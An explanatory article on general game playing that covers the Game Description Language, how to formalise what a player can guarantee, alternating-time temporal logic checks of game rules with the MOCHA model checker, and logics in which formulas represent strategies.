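# Strategy representation and reasoning in general game playing: logical languages for what a player can guarantee

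## Games written as rules, and what it means to guarantee an outcome

General game playing (GGP) is the area of artificial intelligence that builds programs that can play any game from a formal description of its rules. The programmers do not know in advance which games their program will play. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used algorithms designed for chess and could not have played checkers. A general player receives the rules at run time and has to work out everything else from them.

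The field took its present shape in 2005, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held the first International General Game Playing Competition, which then ran every year until 2016. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes how a match runs. A program called the game manager sends each player a start message containing its role, the full rules, a time limit for studying the rules before play begins, and a time limit for each move. At each step, the manager collects the players' moves and computes the new position. The organisers often changed familiar games so that stored knowledge would be of little use. Players might face checkers on a cylindrical board, for example, or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once.

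Because the rules are given as sentences of logic, a program needs some deduction even to list the legal moves. Playing well takes much more, but a program doesn't have to use logic to do it, and most strong entrants chose their moves by sampling random continuations of the game. General rules of thumb can mislead a program. In the final game of the second competition, a variant of checkers with forced moves, a program called Cluneplayer put a heavy weight on limiting its opponent's choice of moves. The best way it could find to do this was to give away its own pieces, mostly without a chance to recapture, even though the rules it had received already implied that this was a bad idea.

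### The Game Description Language

Those rules come in the Game Description Language (GDL), a restricted form of logic programming. An author writes down facts, along with rules of the form "this holds if those hold", and a program derives the rest. Eight reserved words tie the derivations to a game:

| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `role(P)` | P is one of the players |
| `init(F)` | the game starts with fact F in place |
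| `true(F)` | F is a fact about the position now on the board |
| `legal(P,M)` | the rules allow P to choose move M now |
| `does(P,M)` | P chooses move M at this step |
| `next(F)` | F will be a fact once this step's moves are made |
| `terminal` | the game is over |
| `goal(P,V)` | the position now on the board is worth V points to P, from 0 to 100 |

Here are some of the rules of tic-tac-toe. `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capitalized word is a variable. The constant `b` marks a blank cell, and `noop` is a move that has no effect.

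```
role(xplayer).   role(oplayer).
init(cell(1,1,b)).   ...   init(cell(3,3,b)).
init(control(xplayer)).

legal(P, mark(Row,Col)) :- true(control(P)), true(cell(Row,Col,b)).
legal(oplayer, noop) :- true(control(xplayer)).

next(cell(Row,Col,x)) :- true(cell(Row,Col,b)), does(xplayer, mark(Row,Col)).
next(cell(Row,Col,Symbol)) :- true(cell(Row,Col,Symbol)), distinct(Symbol,b).
next(control(oplayer)) :- true(control(xplayer)).

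full_row(Row,Symbol) :- true(cell(Row,1,Symbol)), true(cell(Row,2,Symbol)),
                        true(cell(Row,3,Symbol)).
goal(xplayer,100) :- line(x).
terminal :- line(x).
```

A complete version adds the corresponding rules for the other player, the columns and diagonals, the definition of a line, the draw, and a rule that keeps blank cells blank until they are marked. *Model Checking GDL through MOCHA* (Ruan, van der Hoek and Wooldridge) uses an 82-line version in the competition's Lisp-like prefix notation.

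The words `cell`, `control` and `mark` are the game author's inventions; GDL has no built-in notion of a board or a turn. All players move at every step, so a turn-taking game gives the waiting player `noop` as the only legal move. Facts do not persist by default, because GDL treats whatever a program cannot derive as false. Without the second `next` rule above, every mark would vanish one step after a player made it. GDL also has no built-in numbers. A chess description takes around a thousand lines, according to *Formal Aspects of Strategic Reasoning and Game Playing*, a set of course lectures by Perrussel, Mittelmann and Murano (2024). Some of those lines define which number follows which, because the description stops the game after 200 rounds and has to count them.

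Several syntactic restrictions keep derivations finite and give each description a single meaning. No predicate may depend on its own negation, either directly or through other rules. Every variable in a rule must occur in a positive condition of that rule, and recursive rules must not generate ever larger terms. The restrictions on keywords also build in a view of what a game is. The keyword `next` may appear only in conclusions and `does` only in conditions. Legality, termination and score may not depend on `does`, so the moves open to a player at one step cannot depend on what others choose at that step.

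*Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014) describes GDL as covering games with finitely many players and finitely many legal moves in each state, where moves have no random effects and all players learn each other's moves immediately. This includes chess and Go but excludes backgammon and poker. An extension called GDL-II covers those games by adding one keyword for chance and one for private information.

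### From rules to a model of the game

The competition's organisers explained the keywords informally. In *A Multiagent Semantics for the Game Description Language*, Schiffel and Thielscher made the explanation exact by showing how any valid description G determines a state transition model, which mathematically represents the game's players, states, legal moves, transitions, endings and scores. A state is a finite set of facts.

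- The players are all r for which `role(r)` follows from G, and the initial state consists of all facts f for which `init(f)` follows.
- To examine a state S, add `true(f)` to G for each fact f in S. The legal moves, the scores and whether the game is over are then whatever `legal`, `goal` and `terminal` statements follow.
- To find the successor of S, add `does(r,a)` as well for the move a of each player r. The next state consists of exactly those facts f for which `next(f)` follows.

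In tic-tac-toe, the initial state has ten facts: nine blank cells and `control(xplayer)`. Adding them to the rules yields nine legal moves for the x-player and only `noop` for the o-player. Suppose the x-player takes the centre. With `does(xplayer, mark(2,2))` and `does(oplayer, noop)` added, the full rules yield a cross in the centre, eight blanks and `control(oplayer)`. Those ten facts are the new state.

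Two descriptions that yield the same keyword statements for every state and every joint move describe the same game, even if their rules are written differently. *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) still uses this reading, taking the meaning of a GDL description to be a state transition system.

Nobody draws such a model in full for a large game. A computer can easily handle tic-tac-toe's 5,478 states, 958 of them terminal, but chess has more than 10⁴⁰. In practice, the thousand lines of rules are the only complete account of the game that a program can hold, so it must either derive facts about the whole game from them or estimate those facts from the small part it can search.

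### Strategies and guarantees

A play is a path through the model, from the initial state by legal moves to a terminal one. A strategy is a plan for one player. Ruan and colleagues define it as a function that assigns a legal move to every state. The function ignores how the game reached the state, but this doesn't affect who can win, because under GDL rules the possible futures depend only on the current state. Zhang and Thielscher (2014), in *Representing and Reasoning about Game Strategies*, use a looser definition. They count any set of a player's legal moves as a strategy, so it may recommend one move in a state, several, or none.

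Fix a strategy σ for a player and a state s. Some plays from s agree with σ, namely those in which the player always moves as σ prescribes while everybody else does as they like. The player can guarantee (or force) an outcome X from s if

∃σ ∀λ: if the play λ starts at s and agrees with σ, then λ ends in X.

A player can guarantee X if there is a strategy such that, whatever the others do, X comes about. Most of the meaning depends on the order of the two quantifiers, "there is" and "whatever". CrossDot, a small game that Zhang and Thielscher devised as a running example, can illustrate this. Two players take turns filling a line of m empty boxes, player 1 with crosses and player 2 with dots. The first to fill k adjacent boxes wins, and a full line without a winner is a tie.

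Suppose there are four boxes, k = 2, and player 1 opens in box 2. A second cross in box 1 or box 3 would win. Player 2 has only one move before then, and one dot can neither block both boxes nor make a pair. So player 1 can guarantee a win with the strategy "start in box 2, then fill box 1 if it is empty and box 3 otherwise", which wins against all three possible replies.

If player 1 opens in box 1 instead, player 2 can answer in box 2, which blocks the only threat and creates a threat at box 3. Player 1 then has to fill box 3, player 2 has to fill box 4, and the game is a tie. A careless player 2 would still lose after this opening, so player 1 can win in the everyday sense that some plays of the game end in a win, but cannot guarantee a win.

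### When players move at the same time

The winning plan in CrossDot includes a choice that player 1 makes only after seeing player 2's reply. Player 1 has an opening such that, for every reply, there is an answer that wins. A strategy is a single object that specifies all these answers from the start. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) likewise considers a two-step setting, where player 1 chooses first and player 2 replies, and models player 2's strategies as functions from player 1's choices to replies. Player 2 then has a good reply to every choice exactly when some reply function is good against every choice.

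When players move simultaneously, a player may have a winning move for each move the opponent could make without having one move that wins against all of them. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment, and one of them wants the coins to match. For every coin the opponent might show, there is a coin that matches it, but neither heads nor tails matches both. GDL can describe this game with a rule such as `next(match) :- does(first,C), does(second,C)`. It does not let `legal` depend on `does`, so a player's move cannot be a function of the opponent's move in the same step.

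When players move simultaneously, a player can guarantee an outcome only if one of their moves achieves it against every move the opponents could make. Having some answer to each opposing move is far more common, but it is not a guarantee, because the player must choose without seeing the opponents' moves. A program that searched such a game as if it always moved last would report wins that it cannot force.

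Two opponents can never guarantee opposite outcomes, since playing their strategies against each other would produce a single play that had to end both ways. The converse, that if player 1 cannot force X then player 2 can force its opposite, holds in finite games where players take turns and see everything. In such a game, player 1 can force X if there is a move such that for every reply there is a move … that reaches X. Negating this condition flips every quantifier, and the result describes a plan for player 2 to avoid X. So if neither player can force a win at tic-tac-toe, each can force at least a draw. The converse fails in Matching Pennies, where players choose simultaneously. *Beyond Ability* (2026) points out that neither player can force a match or a mismatch in that game.

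Even a true guarantee loses information. In game theory, a group's alpha power is the collection of all sets of outcomes that the group can ensure by some joint action. A group that can guarantee a win can also guarantee "a win or a draw", so the collection includes every weaker guarantee too. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, take up an objection to this. Given two entries in the collection, one cannot tell whether the same action secures both or different actions do. Their alternative records, for each joint action, the exact set of states it may lead to. The objection applies to guarantees in general, since knowing that a strategy exists does not tell a player what it is.

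### The rules of CrossDot and the mk-game as axioms

To reason about a game inside a logic, one needs its rules as formulas of that logic. Zhang and Thielscher rewrite GDL for this purpose as a small propositional language with one temporal operator, ○, which reads "in the next state". A formula is true or false of a stretch of play. Plain propositions describe its first state, does(a) is true if a is its first move, and ○φ is true if φ holds of the play from the second state onwards. In CrossDot, p(i,j) stands for "box j holds player i's mark" and a(i,j) for the action of putting it there. The game then comes down to eight axioms, for all players i and boxes j:

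```
1.  initial → ¬p(i,j)
2.  initial → turn(1) ∧ ¬turn(2)
3.  wins(i) ↔ some k adjacent boxes j, …, j+k−1 satisfy
              p(i,j) ∧ … ∧ p(i,j+k−1)
4.  terminal ↔ wins(1) ∨ wins(2) ∨ every box j satisfies p(1,j) ∨ p(2,j)
5.  legal(a(i,j)) ↔ ¬(p(1,j) ∨ p(2,j)) ∧ turn(i) ∧ ¬terminal
6.  ○p(i,j) ↔ p(i,j) ∨ does(a(i,j))
7.  turn(1) → ○¬turn(1) ∧ ○turn(2)
8.  turn(2) → ○¬turn(2) ∧ ○turn(1)
```

The phrases "some k adjacent boxes" and "every box" abbreviate finite disjunctions and conjunctions, so the formulas stay propositional. Axiom 6 gives the effect of a move and also keeps old marks in place, which required separate rules in the GDL version of tic-tac-toe.

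For m = 4 and k = 2, consider the line dot, blank, cross, blank with player 1 to move. Axiom 5 makes a(1,2) legal and a(2,2) illegal, since it is not player 2's turn. After a(1,2) the line is dot, cross, cross, blank, and axioms 3 and 4 give wins(1) and terminal. The axioms' state set also contains positions that no play reaches, such as dot, cross, cross, dot. This position is a win for player 1 by the definitions, but the game would have ended before player 2 placed the second dot.

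The mk-game moves this to two dimensions. Zhang and Thielscher (2015), in *A Logic for Reasoning About Game Strategies*, define it on a board of m by m cells, where players x and o alternately mark a cell, x goes first, and the first to get k marks in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. Tic-tac-toe is the 3,3-game and standard Gomoku the 15,5-game. Six axioms suffice, with t for a player, −t for the opponent, and i and j for row and column:

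```
1.  initial → turn(x) ∧ ¬turn(o) ∧ every cell satisfies ¬(p(x,i,j) ∨ p(o,i,j))
2.  wins(t) ↔ for some cell (i,j), one of these holds for all l = 0, …, k−1,
              with every cell on the board:
              p(t,i,j+l),   p(t,i+l,j),   p(t,i+l,j+l),   p(t,i+l,j−l)
3.  terminal ↔ wins(x) ∨ wins(o) ∨ every cell satisfies p(x,i,j) ∨ p(o,i,j)
4.  legal(a(t,i,j)) ↔ ¬(p(x,i,j) ∨ p(o,i,j)) ∧ turn(t) ∧ ¬terminal
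5.  ○p(t,i,j) ↔ p(t,i,j) ∨ does(a(t,i,j))
6.  turn(t) → ○¬turn(t) ∧ ○turn(−t)
```

Axiom 2 is the only one whose content grows in an interesting way. It lists 8 winning lines for tic-tac-toe and 572 for Gomoku.

Both sets of axioms differ from GDL in that only one player acts at a time, each action belongs to one player, and there is no `noop`. This suits board games and rules out the problem with Matching Pennies. Perrussel and colleagues keep GDL's joint moves in their axioms for tic-tac-toe, so they need an extra axiom that makes `noop` legal for the waiting player.

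### What GDL leaves out

GDL can describe which moves a player may make and which move a player makes, but it cannot express a strategy, which recommends moves. Perrussel and colleagues give the simple example of trying to win and, if that is impossible, preventing a loss. Applying the second half of this strategy requires knowing that none of the other available moves would win, so one has to compare the move under consideration with moves the player is not making. Neither a `next` rule nor a formula of the axioms above can make this comparison, because the rule deals with one joint move at a time and the formula is true or false of one stretch of play.

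GDL also cannot express that a player can force an outcome. The keyword `next` describes only the state that follows from moves already chosen, whereas a guarantee concerns all the plays that agree with some strategy. A program may discover by search that it has a forced win, but no sentence of GDL can state this. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such guarantees. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, introduced it for systems whose possible runs are the outcomes of games. ATL does not fill the other gap, however. Zhang and Thielscher, following the logician Johan van Benthem, object that formulas in logics of this family can state that players have a strategy, but the strategy itself never appears in the language.

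GDL also has no rules of inference. A simple reasoner can compute what holds in a given state, which is all a program needs to keep track of a match, but GDL provides no means of proving that something holds in every state. Anyone who reads the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that no cell will ever hold both a cross and a nought, because this is true of the empty board and no legal move can change it. Neither step of that argument can be carried out as a proof in GDL.

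## Checking a game's rules with alternating-time temporal logic

A GDL description can obey every syntactic restriction and still fail to describe a game worth playing. One missing rule may leave a player without a legal move mid-match, let the match run forever, or make it impossible for one side to win. GDL itself provides no way to check for these faults. Early general game-playing programs guessed by playing random games and assuming that a property held if no counterexample turned up. *Verification of General Games with QBF Solvers*, by He, Saffidine and Thielscher, points out that such guesses are unreliable and that a player who acts on a wrong one may play worse.

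Ruan, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Verification of Games in the Game Description Language*, treat a GDL description as a compact representation of an ATL model. A designer can then write a requirement as an ATL formula and have a program decide whether it is true of the game, instead of guessing. Ruan's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Time, Action and Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* (2008), gives the longest account of the method, with the proofs.

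### What a coalition can force

ATL adds to propositional logic an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for each set C of players, or coalition. A temporal operator always comes with it:

```
φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U φ)
```

Here p is an atomic fact, ○ means "in the next state" and □ means "always". The formula φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds until then. The formula ◇φ, read "eventually φ", abbreviates true U φ.

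A joint strategy σ for C gives each member a strategy, again a function from states to legal moves. Let runs(σ,q) be the set of all infinite sequences of states λ[0], λ[1], … that start at q and can occur while the members of C follow σ and everybody else does as they like. Then, at a state q:

```
⟨⟨C⟩⟩○φ       is true iff  ∃σ ∀λ in runs(σ,q):  φ holds at λ[1]
⟨⟨C⟩⟩□φ      is true iff  ∃σ ∀λ in runs(σ,q):  φ holds at λ[u] for every u ≥ 0
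⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true iff  ∃σ ∀λ in runs(σ,q):  ψ holds at some λ[u],

and φ holds at λ[v] for every v < u
```

This extends the earlier definition of a guarantee from one player to groups. In CrossDot with four boxes and k = 2, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇wins(1) is true at the start, since player 1 can force a win by opening in box 2. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(¬p(1,4) U wins(1)) is also true, because this winning plan never uses box 4. If player 1 opens in box 1 instead, the first formula becomes false and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩□¬wins(1) becomes true.

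The empty coalition has no strategy to choose, so ⟨⟨⟩⟩□φ means that φ holds throughout every possible run. A joint strategy for Ag, the coalition of all players, determines every move and so produces a single run, which means ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩◇φ says only that some run reaches φ. Computation tree logic (CTL), an older temporal logic, can express these two cases but not what a coalition of some but not all players can guarantee.

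Some logics let formulas refer to strategies, but in ATL the strategy functions σ appear only in the truth definition. In ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇wins(1), for example, the second operator may pick a different strategy from the first, and the syntax cannot require them to be the same. *Verification of General Games with Imperfect Information using Strategy Logic* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that the translation from GDL to ATL therefore cannot check whether a game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. To test for one, a formula would have to hold the other players' strategies fixed while varying one player's.

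### Turning the rules into a model

The translation starts by removing variables. In tic-tac-toe, the rule that turns a blank cell into a cross has a row variable and a column variable, each with three possible values, so nine variable-free rules replace it. Ruan calls the resulting game description propositional GDL. It is longer than the original, since a rule with c variables over d constants can become as many as dᶜ rules.

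The matching ATL structure is an action-based alternating transition system. It has the states, players, moves and transitions of the state transition model, plus a function that gives the states in which each move is available. Ruan makes three additions.

Each state in the model includes facts about the previous step. For every GDL fact p, a second fact p_old is true if p held in the previous state, and for every move a of player i, a fact done(i,a) is true if i has just made that move. ATL needs these because its atomic facts describe states, whereas a `next` rule connects a state with a move and a successor. Ruan builds the model as a tree so that each state has at most one previous state. The tree is much bigger than the set of board positions. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 5,478 positions but 255,168 complete games. Because each state in a tree has only one history, a strategy can depend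 on the whole history of play even though it is only a function of the state.

The second addition handles the end of the game, since a match is finite but ATL evaluates formulas on infinite runs. Ruan adds a state z, marked by a fact z⊥, and gives each player i a move finᵢ that is available only in terminal states and in z. When all players make these moves, the system goes to z and stays there forever.

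The third deals with negation. ATL does not share GDL's default that underivable facts are false, so a formula has to state both when a fact is true and when it is not. Ruan uses a standard technique from logic programming called completion. Collect all the rules that conclude p, join their conditions with "or", and put "if and only if" between p and the result. If no rule concludes p, the completion is ¬p. In tic-tac-toe, with `open` true while some cell is blank, two of the completed definitions are:

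```
cell(1,1,x) ↔ (cell(1,1,b)_old ∧ done(xplayer, mark(1,1))) ∨ cell(1,1,x)_old
terminal    ↔ line(x) ∨ line(o) ∨ ¬open
```

The first combines the rule for marking a cell with the rule that keeps old marks in place. Completion is safe only if no fact depends on itself. Given the rules "p if q" and "q if p", GDL makes both facts false, but the completion p ↔ q also allows both to be true. This restricts little in practice because, according to He, Mittelmann and colleagues, no description from past competitions contains such a cycle.

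Ruan then encodes the whole description as a single ATL formula with six parts. The parts fix the facts of the initial state, make each state record the previous one, have every player make exactly one move per step, allow exactly the legal moves, impose the completed definitions on every state except the first and z, and send finished games to z. The formula is only polynomially longer than the propositional description. Ruan proves that, given a mild condition on how states record moves, every model of this formula satisfies the same ATL formulas as the game. The proof pairs states of the two models so that paired states have the same facts and each coalition can bring about the same things in one step from either state.

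### Playability conditions

A designer can now write down what a proper game requires. Ruan lets winᵢ stand for `goal(i,100)`, loseᵢ for `goal(i,0)`, and has_legal_moveᵢ for "some move is legal for i". These are the main conditions, which have to hold at the start of the game:

| Condition | ATL formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Playability | ⟨⟨⟩⟩□(¬terminal → ⋀ᵢ has_legal_moveᵢ) | every player has a legal move until the game is over |
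| Termination | ⟨⟨⟩⟩◇terminal | every match ends |
| GameOver | ⟨⟨⟩⟩□((terminal ∧ φ) → ⟨⟨⟩⟩□(terminal ∧ φ)) | nothing changes after the end |
| Turn | ⟨⟨⟩⟩□(turnᵢ ↔ ¬legal(i,noop)) | a player has the turn exactly when it cannot pass |
| Weak winnability | ⋀ᵢ ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩◇winᵢ | for every player, some match ends in a win |
| Strong winnability | ⋁ᵢ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇winᵢ | some player can force a win |
| Fair | ⋀ᵢ ¬⟨⟨Ag∖{i}⟩⟩◇loseᵢ | the others cannot force any player to lose |

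Neither `terminal` nor any legality fact is true in the extra state z, so Playability and GameOver, read literally, would both fail for every game that ends. When stating these conditions, Ruan instead assumes that a terminal state repeats forever, and under that assumption they work as intended.

The first four conditions use only the empty coalition, so CTL could express them too. Strong winnability cannot be expressed in CTL for games with two or more players, because it concerns what one player can guarantee while the others act freely.

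A game is weakly winnable if, for each player, all the players together could make that player win. An opponent who deliberately plays badly counts as cooperating, so this condition rules out only games in which some player cannot win even with the others' help. A game is strongly winnable if a single player can win against any opposition. The competition's specification requires every game to be weakly winnable and every single-player game to be strongly winnable, although the two formulas coincide when there is only one player. The designer of a two-player game would usually want strong winnability to fail, since a game in which one side can force a win from the start is unfair.

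Despite the names, strong winnability doesn't imply weak winnability, because the strong condition concerns *some* player and the weak one concerns *every* player. In CrossDot with three boxes and k = 2, player 1 can open in the middle and complete a pair on the next turn whatever player 2 does, so strong winnability holds. Player 2 places only one dot before the boxes run out and can never make a pair, so weak winnability fails.

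The ATL version of strong winnability also improves on the competition's wording, which refers to a sequence of one player's moves that leads to a win. In four-box CrossDot, player 1 can force a win, but only with a strategy that responds to player 2, who can defeat any fixed sequence by occupying the box player 1 planned to fill second.

In a two-player game where one side's win is the other's loss, Fair is the negation of strong winnability. With three or more players, it also rules out games in which all the others can gang up on one player. Ruan remarks that balance in the wider sense of every player having an equal chance is surprisingly hard to define.

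The same language can express facts about one particular game. That no cell of tic-tac-toe ever holds both marks is, for the first cell,

⟨⟨⟩⟩□¬(cell(1,1,x) ∧ cell(1,1,o)).

A model checker settles this by going through the reachable states, whereas a human reader would give a short argument about the empty board and the legal moves. With the memory facts, a designer can also specify the effect of a move. Ruan writes a formula requiring that it be x's turn if and only if, in every next state, exactly one cell has a cross and was blank a step earlier.

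### Why the check can take exponential time

ATL model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula, provided the model lists every state. A GDL description gives rules instead of listing the states, so it can be much smaller than the model it describes. For example, a game with fifty switches, in which each move flips one switch, has short rules but 2⁵⁰ states, more than 10¹⁵.

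Ruan proves that model checking ATL over propositional GDL is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be done in time exponential in the length of the input and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. The proof of the upper bound uses the single formula that encodes the rules. The property φ holds of the game if and only if this formula together with ¬φ has no model, and deciding whether an ATL formula has a model takes at most exponential time.

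For the lower bound, Ruan uses a game called PEEK-G4. Two players each own a set of on/off variables and take turns setting one of their own. The first to make a given propositional formula true wins. Deciding whether the second player has a winning strategy was already known to be EXPTIME-hard, and a forced win may take a number of moves exponential in the number of variables. The rules are easy to write in GDL, and the question can be written as the ATL formula ⟨⟨2⟩⟩◇win₂. Checking ATL formulas over GDL games is therefore EXPTIME-hard too. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no algorithm can do every such check in polynomial time.

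How bad it gets depends on the kind of rules. Bonnet and Saffidine, in *On the Complexity of General Game Playing*, worked out the cost of deciding whether a given player can force a win, which is a single disjunct of strong winnability:

| Kind of description | Longest play without a repeated state | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No variables, and nearly all facts change only once | polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
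| No variables | exponential | EXPTIME-complete |
| Variables, with terms of bounded size | doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full GDL | unbounded | undecidable |

The first row fits games like tic-tac-toe, where a mark never disappears and only the turn marker keeps changing. Such a game cannot go on for long, so a program can search it using memory polynomial in the length of the description (PSPACE). In the second row, a state still fits in little memory, but play can pass through exponentially many states. The third row accounts for the removal of variables. Ruan's exponential bound applies to the propositional description, which may itself be exponentially longer than the original rules. Full GDL is undecidable because the restriction on recursion limits the size of terms only within one state. A `next` rule may still build a larger term at every step, and with terms of unlimited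 size the rules can simulate any computer program.

He, Saffidine and Thielscher judge ATL model checking practical only for very small games, because it typically has to expand every state. They also show that the complexity falls to PSPACE if ○ is the only temporal operator, so that each formula covers only a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Tic-tac-toe in MOCHA

Ruan and colleagues built a translator, GDL2RML, that converts game descriptions into input for MOCHA, an existing ATL model checker developed by a group that included some of the logic's inventors. MOCHA's input language, the Reactive Modules Language (RML), describes a system as a set of modules. Each module controls some variables and updates them with commands of the form "if this condition holds, set that value".

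GDL2RML turns every role into a module whose only job is to choose a move. One more module, Gmaster, plays the part of the competition's game manager and updates everything else. Gmaster never has a choice, so adding it to a coalition does not change what the coalition can force. The rule for x marking the first cell becomes

```
CELL_1_1=B & DONE_XPLAYER'=MARK_1_1 -> CELL_1_1':=X
```

where a prime refers to the value in the coming round. Three more commands cover a mark by the other player, a cell that is already full, and a blank cell that nobody marks. Some facts depend on others in the same round, as `terminal` depends on `line(x)`. MOCHA updates them in order of dependence, whereas a model checker that updates everything at once needs a workaround. MOCHA also cannot apply rules while it sets the initial values. The translator therefore adds a dummy state before the real start, and every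 formula begins with ⟨⟨⟩⟩○ to step over it.

Ruan and colleagues do not prove the translator correct, since this would first require a formal game semantics for RML. They rely on inspecting the design and on checking properties whose answers they already know. They ran it on Maze, Buttons and tic-tac-toe from the competition's game collection. Each translation took seconds, and MOCHA gave the expected answers. For tic-tac-toe they report the following times on a dual-core 1.8 GHz machine with 2 GB of memory:

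| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GameOver, for a win by x | passed | 2 s |
| Turn | passed | 0.3 s |
| Playability | passed | 0.4 s |
| Termination | passed | 4 min 49 s |
| Weak winnability | passed | 4 min 1 s |
| Strong winnability | failed | 23 s |
| x can force a win from a given position | passed | 1 min 6 s |
| The same, if x marks cell (2,1) first | passed | 1 min 59 s |

This failure is correct, because neither player can force a win at tic-tac-toe. The experiments found no faults in any game description. They tested the tool on games that people already understood, so they do not show how well it would find mistakes in a new description. Ruan and colleagues add that if the tool gave an unexpected answer, it would be unclear whether the description or the translator contained the error.

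The last two rows show how a player might use the checker during a match. Crosses stand in cells (1,1) and (2,2), noughts in (1,2) and (3,3), and x is to move. MOCHA evaluates formulas only at the start of the game, so Ruan and colleagues describe the position by a formula s and check

⟨⟨⟩⟩□(s → ⟨⟨x⟩⟩◇winₓ).

A "yes" means that x has a winning strategy whenever this position arises. It doesn't reveal the strategy, because the formula has no place for one. To find a move, the player has to name a candidate and ask again:

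⟨⟨⟩⟩□(s → ⟨⟨x⟩⟩○(done(x, mark(2,1)) ∧ ⟨⟨x⟩⟩◇winₓ)).

This is also true, since a cross in (2,1) threatens both (2,3) and (3,1). A player who didn't know where to start might have to try several of the five blank cells, at perhaps two minutes each, and then repeat the search on the next turn. Even for a game as small as tic-tac-toe, the authors had to add tags to descriptions by hand to limit the number of variables. They think the translation could be improved, and they leave open what a player should do when the answer to the first question is "no".

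## Strategies as formulas that recommend moves

MOCHA can tell a player that x can force a win, but the player still has to find the move. Johan van Benthem thinks that logics of games have this fault in general. In *In Praise of Strategies* (2010), he complains that game theorists mostly ask whether equilibria exist, and that there are "hardly any explicit languages for defining, comparing, or combining strategies". Logics like ATL don't help much, because their formulas express only that a strategy exists, without describing it, which he calls "∃-sickness". He wants a logic that can express the elementary reasoning about strategies behind results such as Zermelo's theorem, which states that in a finite turn-taking game with nothing hidden, for any condition X, either one player can force X or the other can force its opposite.

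This fault matters more for some tasks than for others. Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, think it sensible to leave strategies out of the formulas if the goal is model checking. But a program that has to store a strategy or reason about one needs it written down, and people usually communicate strategies as rules that pair a condition with an action.

In *Representing and Reasoning about Game Strategies*, the paper that introduced CrossDot, Zhang and Thielscher write a strategy in the same language as the rules of the game and change only what the formula means. But they give up ATL's operator, so none of their formulas can express that a strategy exists.

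### A second meaning for a formula

In the CrossDot axioms, a formula is true or false of a stretch of play. Read as a strategy for player i, the same formula φ stands for a set of moves:

A formula φ can represent a strategy for player i by recommending moves. In a reachable state w, it recommends each legal move a of player i for which φ holds of every continuation that starts from w with a. The strategy Sᵢ(φ) is the set of all such pairs (w, a).

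Plain propositions in φ therefore select states, does(a) selects moves, and ○ selects moves by their effects. Take the advice "fill an empty box next to one of your own marks". As a formula, it says that for some box j, box j is empty, a neighbouring box holds player i's mark, and does(a(i,j)). In CrossDot with four boxes and k = 2, this one line stands for twelve state–move pairs of player 1, which Zhang and Thielscher also list by hand for comparison. The strategy recommends nothing on an empty line. It recommends two moves in the position

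`_ × _ •`

where _ marks an empty box, × a cross and • a dot. The formula ○wins(1), "after this move I have won", picks out the same twelve moves, since with k = 2 a second adjacent cross wins. (The list that the paper prints for it leaves three of them out.)

The same formula can recommend different moves to different players. For example, ○p(1,1) means that box 1 holds a cross in the next state. For player 1, it recommends filling box 1 if the box is empty, and any legal move if a cross is already there. For player 2, who can't place crosses, it recommends nothing until player 1 has filled box 1, and every legal move after that. A formula can also describe the opponent's next move. For player 1, ○does(a(2,1)) recommends only moves that leave player 2 no option except box 1, which is possible when two boxes are left and box 1 is one of them.

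The words "every continuation" cover the player's own later moves as well as the opponent's. In four-box CrossDot, opening in box 2 guarantees player 1 a win on their second move, three steps into the game. Yet ○○○wins(1) recommends nothing at the start, because after opening in box 2 player 1 could still blunder into box 4. Nested ○s cannot express that the player will have a good reply later, so that reply has to come from applying the strategy again in the next state.

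Under this reading, φ ∧ ψ recommends exactly the moves that φ and ψ both recommend, but φ ∨ ψ can recommend moves that neither φ nor ψ recommends. For example, "player 2 fills box 1 next, or doesn't" is a tautology, so as a strategy for player 1 it recommends every legal move. On an empty line, the first half recommends nothing, because no move guarantees that player 2 fills box 1 next. The second half recommends only filling box 1, because no other move prevents player 2 from filling it.

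Zhang and Thielscher count a play that breaks off after one move as a continuation, and they treat every claim about moves beyond the break as true. Taken literally, these conventions make their defence rule, described below, recommend nothing. The paper's strategies work as intended if a continuation always runs to the end of the game and every claim about a move after the end is false.

Any strategy that depends only on which atomic facts hold in the current state can be written as a formula. To prove this, Zhang and Thielscher write a conjunction for each recommended move (w,a), made up of every atomic fact that is true at w, the negation of every atomic fact that is false there, and does(a). The formula is the disjunction of these conjunctions. It is finite even if the game has infinitely many states, because the language has finitely many facts and actions and so only finitely many different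 conjunctions. Every recommended move satisfies its own conjunction. Conversely, if a move (w,a) satisfies the formula, it satisfies the conjunction of some recommended move (w′,a′). Then a is a′ and the same facts hold at w and w′, so the strategy, which depends only on those facts, also recommends a at w.

The theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but the formula may be long. A full plan for tic-tac-toe written this way has thousands of disjuncts. Strategies that depend on the history of play would need an operator for "in the previous state", which the paper leaves to future work.

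### Combining strategies by priority

"Fill a box next to your own mark" has two faults as a plan for a whole game. It is not complete, as it says nothing about the empty line, and it is not deterministic, as it sometimes offers two moves. Prioritised disjunction ▽ deals with the first fault and prioritised conjunction △ with the second. Both take a list of rules, most important first, and work state by state:

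- r₁ ▽ r₂ ▽ … ▽ rₘ recommends at w whatever the first rule on the list with any recommendation at w recommends there.
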